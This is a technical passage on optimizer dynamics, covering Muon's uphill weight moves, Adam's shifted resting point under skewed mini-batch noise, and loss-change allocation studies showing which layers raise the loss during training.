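The last row also shows why the uphill move helps. Freezing the top-right weight while the other three move as before would increase the predicted fall from 6.08 to 6.25, but the update could then stretch an input by a factor of up to 1.07. Scaling the update down to bring that factor back to 1 reduces the predicted fall to 5.83. The uphill weight partly cancels the other weights' effect on the layer's output, so they can move further within the same limit.

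No parameter can be sent uphill under the first two measures, because they ignore the signs of the changes. Reversing an uphill change would increase the predicted fall in loss without making the step larger.

Bernstein and Newhouse give a reason for limiting the stretch. For a single linear layer with squared error, they prove that the loss after an update is at most the original loss, plus the change predicted from the slopes, plus a multiple of the update's squared spectral norm. Minimizing this bound gives an update in Muon's direction. The argument is only suggestive for a whole network. They also consider the norms implicit in existing optimizers somewhat arbitrary choices.

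Smirnova and Kravatskiy (2026), in *Sign compression for Muon*, present SignMuon, which keeps only the sign of each weight's change in Muon's update and moves every weight by the same amount. They constructed a four-by-four gradient on which SignMuon raises the loss by $412\eta$ at every step, even though the loss is linear and no step can overshoot.

Muon lowers the same loss by $1{,}004\eta$ per step, although it moves seven of the sixteen weights uphill. Six of those seven have slopes of magnitude about 324 but move by only $0.019\eta$. SignMuon moves each of the six by a full $\eta$, and they then raise the loss by more than the other weights lower it. Muon's guarantee therefore depends on the sizes of all the changes together.

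The example is an artificial worst case. Smirnova and Kravatskiy found that SignMuon's steps kept pointing downhill on randomly generated bowl-shaped losses. When used to train a small language model, SignMuon reached a loss of 3.288 on held-out text, close to Muon's 3.279 and well below the 3.405 of ordinary sign descent.

### A weight can keep climbing, but a matrix cannot

With momentum or Adam, a parameter can raise the loss by no more than it has already lowered it, if we estimate each step's effect from the slope where the step starts. Muon has no such limit for individual weights. If the gradient in the two-by-two example stays the same for 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, the top-right weight rises by 0.164 and adds 0.164 to the loss without ever having lowered it. The matrix as a whole lowers the loss by 6.08.

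Here a weight keeps growing even though moving down its own slope would shrink it, which cannot happen under plain gradient descent with small steps. But the growth still comes from the same loss, through its slopes with respect to other weights in the matrix, and not from the weight's size or age. It can therefore stop or reverse when those slopes change.

For the whole matrix a limit does hold, even with momentum. Let $M_t = \beta M_{t-1} + G_t$ be the momentum matrix, starting from zero, and let $O_t$ be its nearest orthogonal matrix. Write $\langle X, Y\rangle$ for the sum of the products of matching entries and $\lVert M\rVert_*$ for the sum of the singular values of $M$. Then $\langle M_t, O_t\rangle = \lVert M_t\rVert_*$. The corresponding sum for the previous momentum matrix, $\langle M_{t-1}, O_t\rangle$, cannot exceed $\lVert M_{t-1}\rVert_*$, because $O_t$ never stretches an input.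 The matrix's total loss contribution therefore satisfies

$$-\eta\sum_t\langle G_t, O_t\rangle \;\le\; -\eta\sum_t\big(\lVert M_t\rVert_* - \beta\lVert M_{t-1}\rVert_*\big) \;\le\; 0$$

Old momentum can still make the whole update point uphill on a single step. But over training, other weights in the same matrix must at least offset the harm done by those that move uphill. The result assumes exact orthogonalization and otherwise holds under the same conditions as Adam's budget. A similar calculation covers the Nesterov form of momentum that DeepSeek-V4 uses.

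Whether a weight moves uphill also depends on which weights Muon treats as one matrix. If Muon treated each row of the two-by-two gradient separately, it would only rescale the rows, to (0.949, 0.316) and (0.555, 0.832), and no weight would move uphill. This affects large-scale training, where one matrix may be split across several processors. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) notes that orthogonalizing the pieces separately is not equivalent to orthogonalizing the whole matrix, and describes gathering the pieces first.

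### Muon in large models

Muon spread quickly because it saves computation. *MONA* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Liu and colleagues found it about twice as compute-efficient as AdamW and trained a 16-billion-parameter model on 5.7 trillion tokens (words or word fragments). According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in its loss. Training can evidently be smooth and efficient even when single weights move uphill. The orthogonalization takes between 2% and 17% of total training time, depending on the setup, according to *Gram Newton-Schulz*.

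*Denoise First, Orthogonalize Later* (2026) reports that Muon trained language models worse without momentum. Orthogonalizing raises weak patterns to the same strength as strong ones, and in a single mini-batch some of the weak ones may be mostly noise.

Making updates equally strong in each direction also changes which features grow. In a simplified model of how networks memorize associations, *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) finds that Muon makes nearly equal updates in all the relevant directions, even when some associations are much more common in the data than others.

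Muon's steps do not shrink as the gradient shrinks, so it can overshoot near a solution. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) gives this as one reason Muon's advantage fades late in training. Its language-model experiments suggest that switching from Muon to AdamW preserves Muon's fast early progress and improves the final result.

### Almost any loss-lowering rule is a gradient in some geometry

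Muon and Shampoo follow the gradient of the loss after multiplying it by a positive definite matrix. Almost any rule that lowers the loss can be written this way, so the description doesn't by itself rule out a component gaining at the network's expense.

A strict Lyapunov function is one that falls whenever the system moves. Bárta, Chill and Fašangová (2012), in *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, proved that if a continuous-time system has such a function, then away from the resting points there is a way of measuring lengths and angles that makes the motion steepest descent on that function.

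Shoji and colleagues construct the matrix explicitly for learning rules. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss and let $d$ be any update direction that points downhill, so that $g^\top d$ is negative. Choose vectors $u_1, u_2, \dots$ that span all the directions perpendicular to $d$, and set

$$M = \frac{g\,g^\top}{-g^\top d} + \sum_i u_i u_i^\top$$

Multiplying $M$ by $d$ removes every $u_i$ term and leaves $-g$, so $d = -M^{-1}g$. $M$ is also positive definite. For any nonzero $x$, $x^\top Mx$ is a sum of squares with positive weights, so it is zero only if $x$ is perpendicular to $g$ and to every $u_i$. But any nonzero $x$ perpendicular to every $u_i$ is a nonzero multiple of $d$, so it is not perpendicular to $g$.

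To test what this rules out, take a deliberately unfair rule. Parameter $a$ has a slope of +1 and parameter $b$ a slope of +2. The rule always raises $a$ by one unit, whatever its slope, and lowers $b$ enough for the loss to fall overall. One such direction is $d = (1, -1)$, with loss contributions of +1 and −2. With $u = (1, 1)$, the construction gives

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad -M^{-1}g = -\begin{pmatrix} 5 & -3 \\ -3 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

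A rule written to favor $a$ thus counts as natural gradient descent. The matrix is constructed from the update afterward, so its existence doesn't explain why $a$ grows. So calling an optimizer "only a rescaled gradient" rules out very little about which components gain.

Shoji and colleagues also apply the construction to feedback alignment, which sends errors backward through fixed random weights instead of computing the true gradient. They extend their results to sufficiently small discrete steps and, when updates are noisy, to the average update. For rules that sometimes raise the loss but lower it over a longer window, they use the average loss over that window. They conjecture, but have not proved, that every sequence of updates that produces an overall improvement fits the form.

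How lopsided the matrix has to be is more informative than whether it exists. Lopsidedness here is the ratio of its largest to its smallest stretch, and Shoji and colleagues prove that the smallest possible value is

$$\kappa = \frac{1 + |\sin\psi|}{1 - |\sin\psi|}$$

where $\psi$ is the angle between the update and the steepest direction. For plain gradient descent $\kappa$ is 1. It is about 2.6 for the two-by-two Muon update, 38 for the unfair rule and 40,000 for an update at 89.4 degrees, the extreme case of sign descent described earlier.

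### Where the equivalence stops

Because the theorem makes an exception for resting points, a wasteful component can persist. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12b^2 + \tfrac12c^2$, where $c$ is useless and training starts at $b = 3$ and $c = 0$. A rule first lowers $b$ to 2 while raising $c$ to 1, then lowers $b$ to 0 while leaving $c$ alone, and then stops. The loss falls throughout, from 4.5 to 0.5, so a suitable matrix exists whenever the parameters are moving. But $c$ has grown to 1 and stays there at the network's expense, since setting it to 0 would lower the loss to 0.

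As $b$ approaches 0, the update becomes almost perpendicular to the gradient, and the ratio between the required matrix's largest and smallest stretches grows without limit. If the preconditioner's stretches stayed between two fixed positive numbers, the update could vanish only where the gradient does, so with small steps and exact gradients, the rule could not come to rest with $c$ at 1. Showing that an optimizer cannot preserve a wasteful component in this way therefore requires bounds on its preconditioner.

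With momentum, the energy never rises, but it briefly stops falling when a parameter reverses direction, so it is not a strict Lyapunov function. *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems*, by McLachlan, Quispel and Robidoux, covers such cases by allowing non-symmetric matrices and uses a particle with friction as an example.

A small correction to the energy can make it strict, and the theorem of Bárta and colleagues then applies away from rest. But Bárta proves in *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* that no smooth enough Lyapunov function allows the geometry to extend to a resting point that paths approach in a non-degenerate spiral. The overshooting parameter from the momentum example follows such a spiral when we plot its velocity against its position.

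### No single function, but no cycles

In ordinary coordinates, a preconditioned update need not be the gradient of any function. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12a^2 + \tfrac12ab + \tfrac12b^2$ and the optimizer gives $a$ twice the step size of $b$. In the limit of small steps, the parameters follow

$$\dot a = -2a - b, \qquad \dot b = -\tfrac12a - b$$

If these were the downhill slopes of some smooth function, the effect of $b$ on the motion of $a$ would have to equal the effect of $a$ on the motion of $b$, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter for such a function. Here the two effects are −1 and −½, so no such function exists. So unequal step sizes, even fixed ones, can prevent an optimizer from following an ordinary gradient.

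The parameters still cannot move in a cycle. The loss falls whenever they move, so they cannot return to an earlier point, where the loss was higher. This holds even if the preconditioner changes over time or depends on past gradients, as long as it stays positive definite and the steps are small.

Parameters can cycle when they do not share a loss. If $a$ follows the downhill slope of $ab$ and $b$ follows the downhill slope of $-ab$, then $\dot a = -b$ and $\dot b = a$. The two parameters circle the origin forever, because each one's movement lowers its own loss but raises the other's.

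## With noisy mini-batches, does Adam still aim at the lowest loss?

With noisy mini-batches, Adam settles slightly away from the lowest loss, at a point that fits common examples a little better and rare ones a little worse. Lowering the learning rate does not remove this shift, but using larger mini-batches or averaging squared gradients over more steps shrinks it. At typical settings, the shift is tiny except for patterns that are very rare in the data.

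### Normalizing before averaging

Suppose a single parameter $w$ has to predict a number $x$, which is 0 in 90% of the training examples and 10 in the other 10%. The loss is the average of $(w-x)^2$, which is lowest at the mean, $w = 1$.

At $w = 0.5$, the slope is +1 on each common example and −19 on each rare one. The average slope is $0.9\times1 - 0.1\times19 = -1$, so gradient descent raises $w$ toward 1. The signs of the slopes average +0.8, so sign descent with one example per step lowers $w$ on average, moving it the wrong way as in the earlier three-example case. It settles near 0, the median of the data, where the loss is 10. The lowest possible loss is 9.

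Averaging the slopes before taking the sign fixes most of this. With 32 examples per step, 84% of mini-batches give the correct sign at $w = 0.5$, and sign descent settles near 0.94, the median of the mini-batch averages. *Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data* (2019) analyzes a related case where many machines each send only the signs of their slopes. The combined update follows the median slope, and the gap between the median and the mean limits how close training can get to a point where the true gradient is zero. The gap disappears if the noise is symmetric with a single peak.

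### A rare slope enlarges its own divisor

Adam is much milder than sign descent because it divides by an average over many steps. At $w = 0.5$ the squared slopes are 1 and 361, and their long-run average is 37. The table leaves out momentum and assumes the running average is 37 just before the step. Movements are in units of the learning rate.

| Averaging constant $\beta_2$ | Move on a common example | Move on a rare example | Average move |
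|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sign descent) | −1.00 | +1.00 | −0.80 |
| 0.5 | −0.23 | +1.35 | −0.07 |
| 0.95 | −0.17 | +2.60 | +0.11 |
| 0.999 | −0.16 | +3.11 | +0.16 |

Adam adds the current squared slope to the running average before dividing, so the rare slope of −19 increases its own divisor. The divisor rises from 6.1 to 7.3 when $\beta_2$ is 0.95, and by less than 1% when $\beta_2$ is 0.999. The common slopes don't increase their divisor, so they count for slightly more than they should.

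*AdaShift* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) identifies this link between a slope and its own divisor as the fundamental cause of Adam's failures to converge. Momentum does not break the link, because it spreads a large slope's influence over later steps, when the divisor is still enlarged.

### The Adam vector field

To find out where Adam settles, imagine holding all the parameters still while drawing fresh mini-batches indefinitely, and averaging the updates that Adam would make. Dereich and Jentzen (2024), in *Convergence rates for the Adam optimizer*, call the result the Adam vector field. For parameter $i$ it is

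$$\phi_i(w) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(1-\beta_1)\sum_{k\ge0}\beta_1^k\,g_{i,k}}{\varepsilon+\sqrt{(1-\beta_2)\sum_{k\ge0}\beta_2^k\,g_{i,k}^2}}\right]$$

where $g_{i,k}$ is the slope on the mini-batch drawn $k$ steps ago, always computed at the same point $w$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible draws. The top is Adam's momentum and the bottom its divisor. For plain mini-batch descent, the same procedure gives the negative gradient.

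As the learning rate shrinks, Adam's path approaches the path that follows this field. If Adam converges, it therefore converges to a point where $\phi$ is zero, and the gradient is typically not zero there. On such noisy problems, Adam converges only if the learning rate shrinks toward zero. Otherwise Adam keeps hovering, as plain mini-batch descent does.

Averaging Adam's successive positions removes the hovering but not the shift away from the lowest loss. Dereich and Jentzen (2026) prove in *Central limit theorem for the averaged Adam optimizer* that when Adam converges to a stable zero of its vector field, the average of its positions converges to the same zero.

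### The symmetry theorem

In November 2025, Dereich and colleagues showed exactly when Adam finds the minimum in a simple class of problems. The loss is the squared distance to a random data point that takes one of two different values, and the learning rate shrinks to zero neither too fast nor too slowly. Adam then converges to the minimizer at every mini-batch size if and only if the data are symmetrically distributed, which here means that the two values are equally likely.

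One direction follows from symmetry. At the mean of symmetric data, any sequence of slopes is as likely as the same sequence with every sign reversed. Reversing the signs changes the sign of the numerator in the Adam vector field and leaves the divisor unchanged, so the possible updates cancel in pairs. This direction also holds for bounded data with more than two values.

In skewed data, the pairs do not match. At $w = 1$ in the earlier example, the slope is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. These slopes average zero, but Adam's divisor is larger when a −18 has recently appeared, which shrinks the −18 slopes more than the +2 slopes. Adam therefore moves $w$ down on average.

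The theorem also confirms that the skew requires noise. If every step uses the same data, Adam can reach the minimum of such a loss even with a constant learning rate, as long as it is small enough.

### How far the resting point moves

A short calculation gives the approximate size of the shift. When $\beta_2$ is close to 1, the running average of squared slopes, $V$, stays near its mean, $\mathbb{E}[g^2]$. The inverse of the divisor is then approximately

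$$\frac{1}{\sqrt V} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[g^2]}}\left(1 - \frac{V - \mathbb{E}[g^2]}{2\,\mathbb{E}[g^2]}\right)$$

Multiplying this by the momentum average and setting the mean of the product to zero shows that, near the minimum, Adam rests where

$$\mathbb{E}[g] \approx \kappa\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[g^3]}{2\,\mathbb{E}[g^2]}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{(1-\beta_1)(1-\beta_2)}{1-\beta_1\beta_2}$$

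Plain mini-batch descent hovers around the point where $\mathbb{E}[g]$ is zero. For squared error, let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the data, $\mu_3$ the average cubed distance from the mean (a measure of skew) and $M$ the number of examples in a mini-batch. Averaging $M$ independent slopes divides their variance by $M$ and their skew term by $M^2$, so

$$w_{\text{rest}} - \text{mean} \approx -\frac{\kappa}{M}\,\frac{\mu_3}{2\sigma^2}$$

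In the example, $\mu_3 = 72$ and $\sigma^2 = 9$, so the shift is about $-4\kappa/M$. The resting points with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ are:

| Examples per mini-batch | $\beta_2 = 0.95$ | $\beta_2 = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.862 | 0.9960 |
| 32 | 0.9957 | 0.9999 |

The approximation is least accurate for single examples at $\beta_2 = 0.95$, where the divisor fluctuates most. Momentum reduces the shift by about 30% at $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and by less than 1% at 0.999.

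Dereich and colleagues prove a matching bound for all smooth losses that are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upward at least as much as some fixed bowl. If Adam's parameters stay bounded and the mini-batches are large enough, its distance from the minimum is at most

$$c\,\frac{1-\beta_2}{M} + c'\sqrt\eta$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants that don't depend on $M$ or the current learning rate $\eta$. Halving $1-\beta_2$ or doubling the mini-batch therefore halves the first term. Plain mini-batch descent has only the second term, which comes from ordinary hovering.

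Their simulations suggest that the rates in the first term cannot be improved. In one set, the data were −1 or 0.1 with a mean of 0, and Adam took 600,000 steps with one example per step. The approximation above gives a resting point of about 0.02 when $\beta_2$ is 0.9375 and about 0.0009 when it is 0.998. This is a shift from 0 toward 0.1, the more common value, by less than 2% of the distance between the two values. When the data are symmetric (−1 or 1), the approximation gives no shift.

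Which term is larger depends on the learning rate. With 32 examples per mini-batch and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the shift term without its constant is $0.05/32$, or about 0.0016. The hovering term, also without its constant, is larger until the learning rate falls below about $2.4\times10^{-6}$. Dereich and colleagues note that learning rates often lie between $6\times10^{-7}$ and $10^{-3}$, so the shift term could be larger at the very end of some runs. This comparison is rough because both constants depend on the problem.

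### Earlier counterexamples and the replies to them

Long before the symmetry theorem, researchers knew that Adam could miss the minimum. Kingma and Ba's original paper contained a proof that Adam converges, but in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019, first presented in 2018), Reddi, Kale and Kumar found an error in it. The proof assumed that a parameter's effective step size never grows, but under Adam it grows whenever large slopes fade from the running average.

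Their counterexample has one parameter $x$, confined between −1 and 1. The slope is $C > 2$ on every third step and −1 on the other two. The slopes in each three-step cycle add up to more than zero, so the average loss is lowest at $x = -1$. With $C = 3$, no momentum and $\beta_2 = 0.1$, the three moves settle at −1.05, +0.76 and +0.97 times the learning rate. Each cycle therefore raises $x$ by 0.68 times the learning rate, until it reaches +1, where the average loss is highest.

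Adam can fail without a tiny $\beta_2$. Reddi and colleagues also constructed failures for any fixed constants with $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$, including the default settings, and for slopes in random order. They were responding to poor training seen in practice, where networks with many possible outputs sometimes struggled when a few mini-batches gave large, informative gradients whose influence soon faded.

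Several groups then tried to repair Adam:

- **A divisor that never shrinks.** AMSGrad, the remedy of Reddi and colleagues, divides by the root of the largest running average so far. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found a flaw in its convergence proof too and supplied a corrected one. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) shows that AMSGrad can still end at a local maximum on a simple loss that is not convex.
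- **A divisor that leaves out the current slope.** AdaShift computes the divisor from slopes several steps old. *ADOPT* (2024) excludes the current slope from the divisor and normalizes each slope before adding it to the momentum, which makes the method converge for any $\beta_2$.
- **Constants chosen to suit the data.** In the failures above, the data are designed after the averaging constants are fixed. Later work reversed the order and found that, for a given problem, suitable constants make Adam converge. For a repeating sequence of slopes, a large enough $\beta_1$ also works, because the momentum then averages over whole cycles.

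Heilman and Mohanty (2026) report in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* that AMSGrad has better guarantees but Adam remains more widely used. They also strengthen the counterexample. Earlier versions needed enormous slopes when $\beta_2$ was close to 1. Theirs uses slopes of $2+\delta$, −1 and −1, where $\delta$ is a small positive number, and it works for every choice of the two constants. It also works when the slopes appear in random order, and similar counterexamples work against AdamW and Muon.

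This rarely ruins training because it happens only when $\delta$ is very small. With random order and the default constants, the approximation above implies that Adam moves the wrong way only if the average slope is below about 0.0005, even though every individual slope is at least 1 in size. At $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the threshold is about 0.017. Adam can end up at the worst available value, but only where the loss is nearly flat, so the loss increases only slightly unless the parameter can travel very far.

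### Which components gain

The shift can make a component grow even when that raises the network's loss. In the skewed example, we can write the prediction as $10 - c$, where the component $c$ pulls it down toward the common answer. The full loss is lowest at $c = 9$, where it equals 9. With one example per batch and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, Adam settles at about $c = 9.14$, where the loss is about 9.02. Between these two values, Adam's average update increases $c$ even though this raises the full loss. Plain mini-batch descent would shrink $c$ from the same starting point, so Adam's scaling causes the excess.

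But the growth has a fixed limit, which depends on how slopes vary across examples, not on the size or age of $c$. For this parameter, Adam behaves as if each common example counted about 1.2 times as much as each rare one. With 32 examples per mini-batch, each common example counts about 0.5% more than each rare one.

This reweighting differs from parameter to parameter. The same examples could have a second target, for another parameter $b$, that is 10 in half of them, including all the rare ones, and 0 in the rest. If Adam simply gave the common examples 1.2 times the weight, $b$ would settle at about 4.9. But the slopes for $b$ are symmetric around its best value, so $b$ settles at exactly 5. Adam therefore does not necessarily follow any single reweighted version of the training data. Using one divisor for all parameters would not remove the reweighting either, because a large gradient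 would still increase that divisor.

The effect on common patterns is negligible at the mini-batch sizes of large training runs. If a parameter should be 0 for most examples and some other value for a small fraction $p$ of them, the shift is about $\kappa/(2Mp)$ of the parameter's best value. With 1,000 independent examples per mini-batch, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, this is 0.2% for a pattern that appears in one example out of a hundred.

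For a pattern in one example out of 20,000, the shift is roughly a third. Adam's divisor averages over about 20 steps, or 20,000 examples, so such a pattern appears about once in that window. The approximation is crude at that point, but it shows where the bias becomes substantial. The bias still raises the overall loss very little, because it affects so few examples. Raising $\beta_2$ to 0.999 reduces the shift for the same pattern to about 1%.

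These estimates come from a bowl-shaped loss with one parameter, whereas the losses of real networks are almost never convex, as Dereich and colleagues acknowledge. Mini-batch noise can also influence which solution Adam reaches. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2026) finds that this noise alters the memory effects described earlier, so the best averaging constants depend on the mini-batch size.

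Rare data are at a disadvantage only when they share a parameter with common data that push it in the opposite direction. A parameter used only for a rare word has a slope of zero on most steps, and nothing opposes the occasional large slopes. If its slope is −1 once every hundred steps, gradient descent moves it 1% as fast as a parameter whose slope is always −1. Adam moves it about 10% as fast, because its divisor is small between appearances of the word. The same scaling that slightly favors common examples within a shared parameter speeds up parameters used only for rare examples.

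## How often do parts of a network raise the loss, and what happens when they are stopped?

In small image networks, between 42% and 50% of the parameters raise the loss at a typical step, and a few whole layers raise it over an entire training run. Freezing a layer that raised the loss improved training in one network and worsened it in another. In language models, blocking individual parameter updates that would raise the loss usually reduces prediction error a little, but so does blocking updates at random.

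### Splitting the loss between parameters

Lan and colleagues call their accounting method Loss Change Allocation. It starts from an exact identity. Along any path from the initial parameters $w_0$ to the final parameters $w_T$,

$$L(w_T) - L(w_0) = \int \nabla L(w)\cdot dw = \sum_i \int g_i\,dw_i$$

Each integral in the sum is one parameter's loss contribution. The path between the two points affects how the total is split between parameters, but not the total itself. For example, if both parameters in the earlier network with output $a + b$ and a target of 3 rise together from 0 to 1.5, each contributes −2.25. If $a$ rises first and $b$ follows, $a$ contributes −3.375 and $b$ only −1.125, although the final network is identical. Lan and colleagues use the path that the optimizer took, so their results depend on when each parameter moved as well as where it ended up.

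Training uses mini-batches, but the gradient in the integral is computed on the whole training set. This reveals parameters whose movement lowers the loss on one mini-batch but raises it on the full data. When the gradient changed too much within a step, Lan and colleagues computed it at more points, until the error in that step's loss change was below 0.001.

Computing the extra gradients for ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, took 18 to 20 seconds per step on one processor, or more than a day for 5,000 steps. Lan and colleagues therefore studied small networks, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) or small color photographs (CIFAR-10). They kept the learning rate constant and did not use weight decay.

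### Nearly half of the parameters hurt

A parameter helps at a given step if its loss contribution is negative and hurts if it is positive. The table shows the average share of parameters that helped, excluding those with no effect.

| Network | Data | Parameters | SGD with momentum | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 84,060 | 57.8% | 55.8% |
| LeNet | MNIST | 808,970 | 54.0% | 51.8% |
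| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 273,066 | 50.7% | 50.3% |
| AllCNN | CIFAR-10 | 1,371,658 | 51.1% | 50.2% |

Momentum is not the main reason these figures are so low. When Lan and colleagues trained the fully connected network without momentum, only 53.7% of parameters helped, fewer than with momentum. They used a learning rate ten times as high in that run, so the long-run step length was about the same. Momentum may have raised the percentage by averaging out some mini-batch noise.

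Noise alone could produce a figure close to 50%. Suppose a parameter's mini-batch slopes follow a bell curve around the true slope, with a standard deviation fifty times that slope. Plain gradient descent then moves the parameter the right way in 50.8% of steps. The parameter still makes progress because its average movement follows the true slope. When Lan and colleagues trained the ResNet with mini-batches of 5,000 images, a tenth of the data, the share that helped rose to 56.2%, although the network became significantly worse on new images. Across the settings that trained well, the share stayed between 50.3% and 51.6%.

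Parameters also raise the loss by swinging across valleys. In the ResNet trained by SGD, the average parameter reversed direction every 6.7 steps, and its slope on the full data changed sign every 9.5 steps. Lan and colleagues plotted two parameters from the last layer, and in both, the movement and the slope rose and fell together. Each parameter lowered the loss on its way to the bottom of a valley, then raised it as momentum carried it up the other side.

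Different parameters raise the loss at different steps. Zhou and colleagues report that the ResNet parameters that lowered the loss least often still did so in 48% of steps, while those that lowered it most often did so in 53%. These percentages don't reflect the size of each contribution. Because a few contributions are very large, a parameter can lower the loss in most steps and still raise it overall.

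Layers also tend to make progress at the same training steps. For each digit and each layer of the fully connected network, Lan and colleagues picked out the 20 steps at which the layer did most to lower the loss on that digit. On average, 9.4 of these steps coincided across all three layers, compared with only 0.4 after they shifted each layer's record at random by up to two steps.

### Layers that hurt over a whole run

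Summing the contributions of all the parameters in a layer removes much of the noise. In the ResNet trained by SGD, the first and last layers raised the loss over the whole of training, while every other layer lowered it. This pattern held across ten runs.

Every layer lowered the loss in the fully connected network and in LeNet when they were trained with SGD. In AllCNN, the last layer raised the loss under SGD, but no layer did under Adam. In the ResNet trained with Adam, the first layer consistently raised the loss, and the last two layers did so in some runs.

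Lan and colleagues then froze layers to see whether the network would do better without their movement.

- **Last layer of the ResNet.** Freezing it at its random starting values lowered the final loss on both training and test data. The other layers helped less than before, but the network lost less from this than it gained from stopping the last layer. Cutting the last layer's learning rate tenfold had a similar effect.
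- **First layer of the ResNet.** Freezing it did not improve the final loss, because the other layers, especially the next two, helped less. The first layer had helped for a few hundred steps before it began to hurt, so Lan and colleagues also tried freezing it at its best point. That did not improve the final loss either.
- **Last layer of AllCNN.** This layer also hurt, but freezing it made the final loss worse.

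A positive total is therefore a poor guide to whether a network would do better if the layer were frozen. The total measures how the loss changed as the layer moved, given how the other layers moved, but freezing the layer changes how the others move.

### Changing the lag of one layer

Lan and colleagues suspected that the last layer raised the loss because it responded later than the others. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12yx^2$, where $x$ is in the last layer and $y$ is in another layer. While $y = 1$, $x$ overshoots from 0 to 1 and raises the loss by 0.5. Then $y$ falls to 0.5, which lowers the loss by 0.25 and makes it less steep in $x$. When $x$ returns to 0, it therefore lowers the loss by only the remaining 0.25. The total is +0.25 for $x$ and −0.25 for $y$, even though the loss is back where it started.

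To test the idea, the researchers changed the momentum of the last layer alone. A momentum of $n/(n+1)$ gives a lag of $n$ steps, so they set the last layer's lag to each whole number from 9 down to 0 while keeping every other layer at 9. As its lag shrank, the last layer went from raising the loss to lowering it a great deal, and its total effect on the loss changed almost linearly with the lag. The other layers, especially those nearby, lowered the loss less, and eventually the neighboring layers raised it.

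Lowering momentum from 0.9 to 0 may have changed more than the lag. Under the heavy-ball rule, it also makes a layer's long-run steps ten times shorter, unless the learning rate rises to compensate. The earlier run with a tenfold lower learning rate shortened the steps by the same factor but kept the lag at 9, and its last layer contributed about as little as a frozen layer. Shorter steps can therefore explain why the layer stopped raising the loss, but not why it began to lower it so much.

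Lan and colleagues write that the last layer begins to "steal progress" from the others, and Zhou and colleagues that it pulls ahead "at the expense of other layers." Both phrases suggest a conflict, but much of the effect could come from how the change in loss is divided among the layers. Their contributions must add up to the change in the network's loss, so if that change stays about the same, one layer can get more credit only if others get less. In the $x$ and $y$ example, an earlier return by $x$ would have moved credit from $y$ to $x$ without changing the final loss.

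The published charts for this experiment show how the contributions shifted, but not whether the last layer grew or the final loss got worse. They therefore do not establish that the last layer gained at the network's expense.

The freezing experiment is stronger evidence of real harm, since the ResNet reached a lower loss when its last layer did not move. But lowering that layer's learning rate while keeping its momentum at 0.9 worked about as well. The harm therefore depended on step length, and there is no sign that the layer's size or age kept it moving.

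### Why the budget did not rule this out

Momentum cannot give any component a positive total if the parameters start from rest, the learning rate and momentum coefficient stay fixed, and the optimizer takes very small steps along exact gradients. Two layers of the ResNet had positive totals anyway. Its training met the first two conditions, but the steps were not very small and the gradients were not exact.

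First, the steps were large. For the ResNet trained by SGD, the slopes at the start of each step predicted a total fall in loss almost 13 times as large as the real one. Curvature within the steps canceled the rest. The network's progress was therefore a small difference between two large amounts, and a layer can have a positive total if curvature raises the loss slightly more than the layer's slopes lower it.

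Second, the gradients were noisy, and noise can raise the loss on average when the loss is curved. Zhou and colleagues argue that noise alone cannot explain a positive total because mini-batch errors average out to zero, but the effects of those errors on a curved loss do not. Suppose a parameter is at the minimum of $\tfrac12x^2$, and the mini-batch slope is equally likely to be +1 or −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter moves 0.1 left or right, and the loss rises by 0.005 either way. Momentum adds to the rise by carrying the parameter further in the same direction on the next steps.

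Most likely, noise and long steps raised the loss, and differences in lag affected which layers' totals included the rise. Training the same ResNet with exact gradients and much shorter steps would test this, since the budget predicts that no layer would then raise the loss.

### Blocking uphill moves one parameter at a time

Freezing a layer stops its helpful moves along with its harmful ones. Liang and colleagues, who presented their work at the ICLR conference in 2026, block only the moves that point uphill. Their cautious optimizers take the change $\Delta w_i$ that an ordinary optimizer proposes for each parameter, compare it with the current slope $g_i$, and replace it with

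$$\Delta w_i' = \begin{cases} \Delta w_i / r & \text{if } g_i\,\Delta w_i < 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $r$ is the fraction of parameters whose proposed changes point downhill. Dividing by $r$ lengthens the remaining moves to make up for the blocked ones. (The formula leaves out a small constant that prevents division by zero.)

Suppose four parameters have slopes of 2, −1, 0.5 and 3, and the optimizer's update would change them by −0.2, +0.1, +0.1 and −0.3. Only the third change would raise the loss. Based on the slopes, the predicted fall in loss is 1.35 for the original update and 1.40 with the third change blocked. Dividing the other three changes by ¾ increases the predicted fall to 1.87. Most of the improvement in this example therefore comes from the longer steps rather than from blocking the third change.

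The momentum average keeps updating while a parameter is blocked, so a parameter with a steady nonzero slope cannot stay blocked forever. In the earlier overshooting example, $x$ crosses the minimum and reaches −0.029. Without the rescaling, the cautious rule would hold it there for 21 steps, until the new slopes had reversed its velocity. With ordinary momentum, $x$ continued to −0.604.

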